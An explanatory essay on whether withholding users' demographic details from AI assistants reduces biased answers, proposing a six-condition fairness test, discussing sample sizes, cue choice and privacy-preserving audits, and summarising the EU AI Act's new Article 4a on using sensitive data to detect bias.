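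Missing information can't fully explain why the chatbots' film recommendations hardly differed between men and women. Their haircut recommendations did differ, which shows that they often had or inferred the user's gender. They seem to have made little use of it where it mattered less. Race can't be checked this way, because even the haircut recommendations differed little between Black and White users.

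Small samples are another reason for the gap. A comparison of 200 people with 200 others would miss a difference of one answer in a thousand, so a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the groups were treated equally. The participants were also mostly aged 25 to 44 and probably more used to technology than average, and the sample was not designed to compare Asian or Latino users, or to compare users by religion or disability. None of the questions asked what salary to request.

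It helps to separate how often a model knows a user's group from what it does when it knows:

average difference = share of chats in which the group is known × difference when it is known

In a hypothetical case where a model knows a user's diagnosis in 2% of chats and this shifts its advice by 30 percentage points, the average difference across all chats is 0.6 points. A field study of a few hundred people would probably not detect that difference, even though users who mentioned the diagnosis would get very different advice. Experiments that state the user's identity estimate the effect when the model has that information, while studies of real accounts estimate something closer to the average across all chats.

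The extreme results are therefore unrealistic for the average user but may be realistic for people who state their group. Someone who writes that they are autistic and asks whether to go out for drinks is doing almost exactly what the simulated users did in the experiment by Wohn and colleagues. Withholding that information could change this person's answer a lot, even if withholding user information barely changed the average answer.

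### Memory since 2025 and the number of chats

The share of chats in which an assistant has information about a user's group has probably grown since Wang, Beeghly and colleagues ran their study. At that time, short saved notes were a main source of personalisation in ChatGPT. Assistants can now draw on whole chat histories, and sometimes on email and photos, so they have many more chances to find revealing details such as a railcard or a choir.

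More information doesn't necessarily mean more bias, because a long history contains individual detail as well as demographic cues. The gaps between groups in suggested salaries were small when models had read users' real conversations. A new field study, with current assistants and full histories, would be needed to show whether the cues increase bias more than the individual detail reduces it.

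Rare harms also add up across many users. Suppose an assistant knows the user's name in 15% of chats, as ChatGPT did in 2024, and the name leads to a harmful stereotype in one in every thousand of those chats. Then 100 million chats would produce 15,000 stereotyped answers. Someone who had 1,000 chats a year in which the assistant knew their name would receive about one stereotyped answer a year on average.

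How much those answers matter depends on the request. A fairytale with a helpless princess does less damage than a low salary figure, but Eloundou and colleagues found the highest rates of such answers in stories. Few story requests need the user's name, so an assistant could leave it out of them and remove the largest bias in that study without making the stories worse.

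## How a fairness evaluation would test withholding

Published studies have each tested part of the dispute over withholding. Zhang and colleagues used invented users who supplied no individuating facts, and Jiang and colleagues measured how well a model predicted people's survey answers, not how well it served them. A more complete test would run all the options on the same requests. The design proposed below would do this using published methods.

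### Six versions of each request

The evaluator sends a model the same question six times, changing only the information given about the user. For Dorothy's question about her £5,000, the versions might look like this.

| Condition | What the model reads besides the question |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing |
| Label only | The user is a 74-year-old woman |
| Facts only | The user taught maths, has compared index funds and has a pension that covers living costs |
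| Both | The label and the facts |
| Filtered | Whatever a relevance filter passes on from the label and the facts |
| Instructed | The label and the facts, with an instruction to ignore age and sex |

Defenders of withholding recommend the "facts only" version, and a user who turns memory off gets roughly the "no information" version. It is also hard to keep demographic hints out of the conditions. Dorothy's pension hints at her age, and her original message mentioned a husband, so the evaluator would have to remove that mention or accept that all six versions suggest her sex.

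The test needs both matched and unmatched users. For matched users, the evaluator writes the facts and changes only the label, so that Dorothy becomes a 74-year-old man with the same career and pension. Some facts can't be matched, since a thirty-year-old can't have taught for thirty years. Withholding is also bound to succeed with matched users, because their text is identical once the label is removed. Testing it on them is still useful because any remaining differences between the responses show how much responses vary by chance.

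An evaluator needs real users to test whether withholding works when proxy cues remain. Volunteers would supply their own facts and messages and tell the evaluator which groups they belong to. A gap between groups in the "facts only" condition could mean that the model inferred the missing label, but it could also be legitimate. For example, if the men in the sample have longer careers than the women, higher salary suggestions for the men may be right. The evaluator would have to compare people with similar careers or use questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking.

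### What each position predicts

The three main positions differ on most of the conditions. The table's predictions cover questions where group membership shouldn't matter. The last column also covers matters of taste.

| Condition | Withhold the label | Tell the assistant more | Generic answers aren't neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | No gap, but less useful than facts | Least useful answers | Same answers, less useful to some groups |
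| Label only | Large gap | Largest gap | More useful to groups the default misses |
| Facts only | Little gap, as useful as both | Little gap, as useful as both | Still less useful to some groups |
| Both | Gap remains | Little gap | Most useful to every group |
| Filtered | Same as facts only | Little gap, if the facts get through | Useful only if the filter keeps the right labels |
| Instructed | Gap shrinks but remains | Little gap left to remove | Some useful tailoring lost |

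Defenders of withholding and those who want to tell the assistant more agree about the "facts only" condition but disagree about "both", so "both" is the most informative condition. Under Phelps's formula, facts with a reliability of 0.8 should shrink a 20-point gap to 4 points. If the gap stayed near 20, that would count heavily against the idea that individual detail displaces stereotypes. A gap no larger than expected by chance would count against withholding, since there would be no bias left for it to remove.

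Two other results would weaken the case for withholding. If answers to real users differed as much with "facts only" as with "both", even after allowing for legitimate differences, proxy cues would have made deleting the label ineffective. If the "instructed" condition matched "facts only" in every group, developers could leave the label in the prompt, where it would be available for questions that need it.

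The criticism of generic answers would weaken if every group found the "no information" answers equally useful, or if adding a label didn't help the groups that found them less useful. A relevance filter's answers should match the "facts only" answers when the label is irrelevant and the "both" answers when it is relevant. A filter that met the first condition but dropped a pregnancy from a question about ibuprofen would fail.

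The evaluator should publish the predictions before running the test, because with this many comparisons, almost any result could be made to look like a success afterwards. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, does this and also specifies in advance which comparisons are tests and which are only descriptive.

### Choosing the questions

Objective questions, such as those on exams, are the easiest to score because every user should get the same correct answer. Advice about salaries or symptoms is closer to what people worry about, and the evaluator can write each case to include every fact the answer should depend on. Recommendations of films or neighbourhoods have no correct answer, so users have to judge them.

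The test also needs questions where group membership should change the answer, such as which painkiller a pregnant user can take. The evaluator could pair each of these with a question from the same user where the attribute is irrelevant, such as a request for help with a cover letter. An assistant that always used the attribute, or never used it, would do badly on one of the two questions.

An evaluation that asks only one kind of question can miss differences in how models respond to different groups. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* tested 18 combinations of attribute and cue for significant differences between groups in each task. It found them in 11 combinations when models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute and in 10 when users asked whether to see a doctor, but in only three for political questions.

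The choice of attributes matters for the same reason. In the January 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues reported that accuracy on common misconceptions varied most with the user's education, accuracy on hard exam questions with gender, and refusals of harmful requests with career. The preprint used a different set of harmful requests from the later version, and the instruction to ignore identity again raised the bias score, by 32% on average. This is a good reason to include safety questions in the "instructed" condition, even though an evaluator might expect the instruction not to affect them.

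Many bias tests allow only a yes, a no or a number, which makes the answers easy to compare. But the lists of suggestions in PRISK lost useful options, and a yes-or-no question could not have revealed that loss. At least some questions in a fairness evaluation should let the model answer as it would for a real user.

### What to measure

The most obvious measure is the gap between groups, such as the difference in accuracy between older and younger users. With more than two groups, the evaluator can use the personalization bias score. But a low score doesn't mean anyone is well served, as these invented results show.

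| System | Older users | Middle-aged users | Younger users | Bias score | Average change from no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Label only | 70% | 79% | 82% | 4.7 | −3 |
| Facts only | 84% | 86% | 88% | 1.3 | +6 |
| Filtered, with a bad filter | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | −20 |

The bad filter gives every group equally poor results, so its bias score is 0, which is better than the score for "facts only", even though every group does far better with "facts only". Comparing each group with its own result under "no information" shows that all three groups score 20 points lower with the bad filter.

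Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested ways of making predictions from US census data fairer. One method set different cut-offs for different groups to equalise their error rates. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both across the population and in the group with the lowest accuracy. These figures exaggerate the damage because plain accuracy rewards a model for guessing the more common answer, but a measure that corrected for this still showed losses of 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making people worse off without helping anyone. Under one of the audit's selection rules, a method qualifies only if its accuracy is within one point of the untreated model's. A test of withholding could set a similar limit for each group.

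The comparison with "no information" also shows effects that have little to do with groups. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* found that average salary suggestions for men, women and others differed by around $100. Each average differed by more than that from what the model suggested when it had read no earlier conversation. An evaluator who measured only the gap between genders would have missed this larger effect.

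Accuracy doesn't measure whether a recommendation suits someone, so users should rate the usefulness of their own answers without knowing which condition produced each one. Rating one answer at a time may not be enough, since PRISK's raters scored full and narrowed lists about the same. Volunteers could instead compare two answers side by side and say which they would rather have received.

The evaluator should also report how many people in each group strongly disliked an answer. Autistic interviewees disagreed sharply about the same cautious advice, and an average rating would hide that some found it patronising.

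The last measure is how much the answers vary within a demographic group. If every 74-year-old woman gets the same advice about savings, the model is probably basing it on age and gender. When the model also reads about their pensions and plans, its advice to them should differ. The homogenization rate is a related measure, but it also penalises sensible guesses from limited information.

A wide spread isn't necessarily a good sign either, because an earlier conversation can change a suggested salary far more than the user's group does. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the suggestions vary with relevant facts, such as experience, or with irrelevant ones, such as whether the user once chatted about luxury travel.

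Each measure also needs a baseline for how much it varies by chance. Tomar found that hiding people's group labels changed which method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random starting point changed the recommendation in 53.8%. Running each condition at least twice would show how much of an apparent effect is chance variation.

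### Why one demographic cue is not enough

The "label only" condition could state the user's race, supply a typical name or include an old conversation. Researchers often choose one of these and treat the result as the effect of race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice matters, using 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether something that happened to them was illegal. The demographic cue was a first name, an earlier conversation, a stated label in the assistant's memory or, for race only, dialect.

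For both race and gender, two cues for the same attribute produced opposite results about which group did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, and the differences were too large to be chance. Tonneau and colleagues used the direction that most cues agreed on as the reference. A single cue gave a different direction 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender.

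Tonneau and colleagues found that the type of cue used to signal a user's group affected a model's answers more than the group did. They compared the model's answers with each cue to its answers without any cue. The resulting changes had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and white users signalled in the same way, and about 0.66 between members of the same group signalled in different ways.

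Part of the explanation is that models recognise some cues much more often than others. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a stated label, 9.7% from dialect and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. For names, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list used. But OLMo 2 never inferred that a user was Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. OLMo 2 seems to have reacted to the wording itself, which deleting the user's race from memory would not prevent.

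*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* reached a similar conclusion from about 10.5 million responses, covering seven models, six cues and 24 combinations of task and attribute. A name in the hidden instructions that a developer gives the model produced significant differences between groups in only one of the 24 combinations, while real chat histories did so in nine and a statement by the user in 20. Other cues were poor substitutes for the real histories, since at least one other cue produced the same pattern of differences in only two of those nine combinations.

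In one of its results, the models advised users to see a doctor more than 10 percentage points more often when the users stated that they were older. Kearney and colleagues had found the reverse with real conversations. The studies used different models, so the difference in cues may not explain the whole reversal, but an evaluator who relied on either result alone could draw the wrong conclusion about how an assistant treats older people.

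*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* also reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the models' answers under different cues. These correlations do not establish that the cues are interchangeable, because the answers depend mostly on the question. Tonneau and colleagues removed the question's effect by looking only at how each cue changed the answer.

Four of the six conditions in the test include a label. The evaluator should run each of those four with at least four separate cues for the label, namely a saved note, a name, a statement by the user and an earlier conversation. With these four cues, each request has 18 versions instead of six. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across them instead of one pooled figure. This especially suits a test of withholding, because each cue corresponds to something different that a developer could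 delete. If saved notes had a large effect and names had none, that would be a reason to remove the notes and leave the names.

### How many answers the test needs

Harmful stereotypes are rare enough in ordinary use that a small test would miss them. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes at rates of roughly 0.1% overall and 2% in one older model's stories. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether withholding halves either rate. For each observation, a judge looks at a pair of answers to the same request, written for users from two groups, and marks the pair as stereotyped or not.

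By convention, the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of pairs needed in each condition is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the rate without withholding and p₂ the rate with it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. Halving a rate of 0.1% means detecting a difference of only 0.05 percentage points, which takes about 47,000 pairs in each condition. Halving a rate of 2% takes about 2,300. If all 18 versions of each request had to meet the higher figure, the evaluator would need about 850,000 pairs, or 1.7 million answers.

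The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, that the judge makes no mistakes and that only one comparison is made. The table shows how the numbers change under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Pairs to halve 0.1% | Pairs to halve 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 47,000 | 2,300 |
| Ten comparisons, with a correction for testing so many | 80,000 | 3,900 |
| Chance produces 0.5% of pairs in each direction | 675,000 | 3,900 |
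| Same requests in both conditions, best case | 16,000 | 800 |

The third row matters most for rare stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues report a net score, so a score of 0.1% could come from 0.6% of pairs that fit a stereotype and 0.5% that reverse it. Pairs that fit or reverse the stereotype by chance cancel out in the average, but they add so much noise that the evaluator would need about 14 times as many pairs.

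Using the same requests in both conditions can reduce the number of requests needed. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, in an evaluation of video models, that only items on which two conditions disagree carry information about which is better. In the best case, withholding removes half of the stereotypes and never creates a new one, so the few disagreements nearly all point the same way. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a more typical result: across 40 benchmark comparisons, pairing cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15.

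Ten answers to one request about electrical engineering give an evaluator less information than single answers to ten different requests, because a request that brings out a stereotype once will probably do so again. *Qistas* corrects its sample sizes for this kind of similarity between questions written from the same template.

Most bias tests are much smaller than 47,000 pairs. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs in its final stage and reported 52 biases of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval included zero. *Qistas* raised its set of refusal questions from 30 pairs to 50, because with 30 it could have detected only flagrant bias. Even with 50, it could reliably detect a three-to-one imbalance only if the model treated the two groups differently in about 30 or more pairs. Tests of that size can find a badly biased assistant,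 but they can't show that withholding has halved a rare problem.

If an evaluator finds no stereotypes in 3,000 independent pairs, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. The evaluator could sensibly start with requests where stereotypes are more common, such as those for stories or salary advice, and then weight the results by how often people make those requests.

### Auditing without knowing users' groups

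Withholding makes its own results hard to check, because a developer that never learns its users' sex, race or religion can't tell whether its assistant serves one group worse than another. The developer could prove that no prompt contains anyone's race while Black users still get less useful answers because of their dialect or because the assistant's default answers don't suit them.

Evaluators who invent users don't need to find out which group each one belongs to, because they assign it themselves. Replaying real chats under different names, as Eloundou and colleagues did, doesn't require knowing anyone's true group either. These methods are enough for the matched half of the six-condition test. They can't show whether facts about real users reveal their group, or which answers those users would find useful.

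Volunteers can supply that information, but they may not resemble other users. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at LinkedIn, where only about 6% of US members have reported their race or ethnicity. The team tried to correct statistically for who had volunteered, and the resulting estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to calibrate. Comparisons between conditions in the six-condition test are less affected by this problem, because each volunteer sees answers from every condition. A difference in usefulness between "facts only" and "both" would be real for those volunteers, though it might not hold for everyone.

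LinkedIn's solution was to estimate race for the audit and keep the estimates away from the teams that run its products. The method works in four steps:

1. One team estimates the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic groups, using surname, location and census figures. It combines these estimates with the volunteers' own reports, after adding random errors to the reports to protect the people who made them.
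2. A product team supplies each member's results, such as how highly an AI system ranked them. Both teams encrypt what they hold.
3. Software matches the records and adds up the results for each group without decrypting any individual's data. If a member has a 70% chance of being Black, 0.7 of their result counts towards the average for Black members.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes the data about individuals.

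An AI company could use the same arrangement to compare how often each group rejects an answer or has to rephrase a question. The estimates are themselves demographic generalisations, but they don't affect anyone's answer. Disability and education are hard to estimate from a surname and a location, and errors in the estimates can distort the measured gap between groups. The method also depends on US census tables, so a European developer would need equivalent figures.

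People outside the company can also audit a deployed model. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that the auditor could be a regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users, none of whom need access to the model's internal workings. Users know their own demographic groups and can compare answers with memory on and off. They usually can't set up the "filtered" condition, or remove one label from memory while leaving every proxy in place, so a full test would need the developer's cooperation.

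### What EU law allows

European data protection law restricts the use of the most sensitive personal data, which might seem to rule out this kind of audit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the rules by adding Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

The AI Act previously let only providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to companies that deploy those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, including general-purpose assistants. For these assistants, the use must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and the suspected bias must be likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

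Six further conditions apply. The company can use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective. It must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation and limits on reuse, and control and document who has access. It can't pass the data to other parties. It must delete the data once it corrects the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and it must record why using the data was strictly necessary.

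A developer would therefore have to consider invented users first. It could argue that invented users aren't enough, because studies have found far more stereotyping with these than in people's own accounts. The ban on passing data to other parties is a bigger obstacle to independent checking. A developer that relied on Article 4a couldn't simply hand its records to university researchers, although volunteers could give researchers their own information directly.

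The sensitive categories also don't cover every attribute that can bias an answer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, they include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and education are not among them, so a developer can audit for differences between men and women under the ordinary data protection rules, without meeting the six conditions.

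Before the law passed, the EU's data protection authorities asked for the extended permission to remain limited to what is "strictly necessary", as the National Law Review reported, and the final text uses those words. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that making sensitive data easier to process is especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. A leaked list of disabled users could do more harm than a slightly worse recommendation, which is a reason to keep such data for as short a time as possible.

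The rules may change again. EU governments agreed their position on a separate bill about personal data in October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org. For now, Article 4a permits developers of ordinary assistants to look for bias in this way but doesn't require it, so a company that stores no demographic data can still choose not to check whether its assistant serves some groups worse than others.
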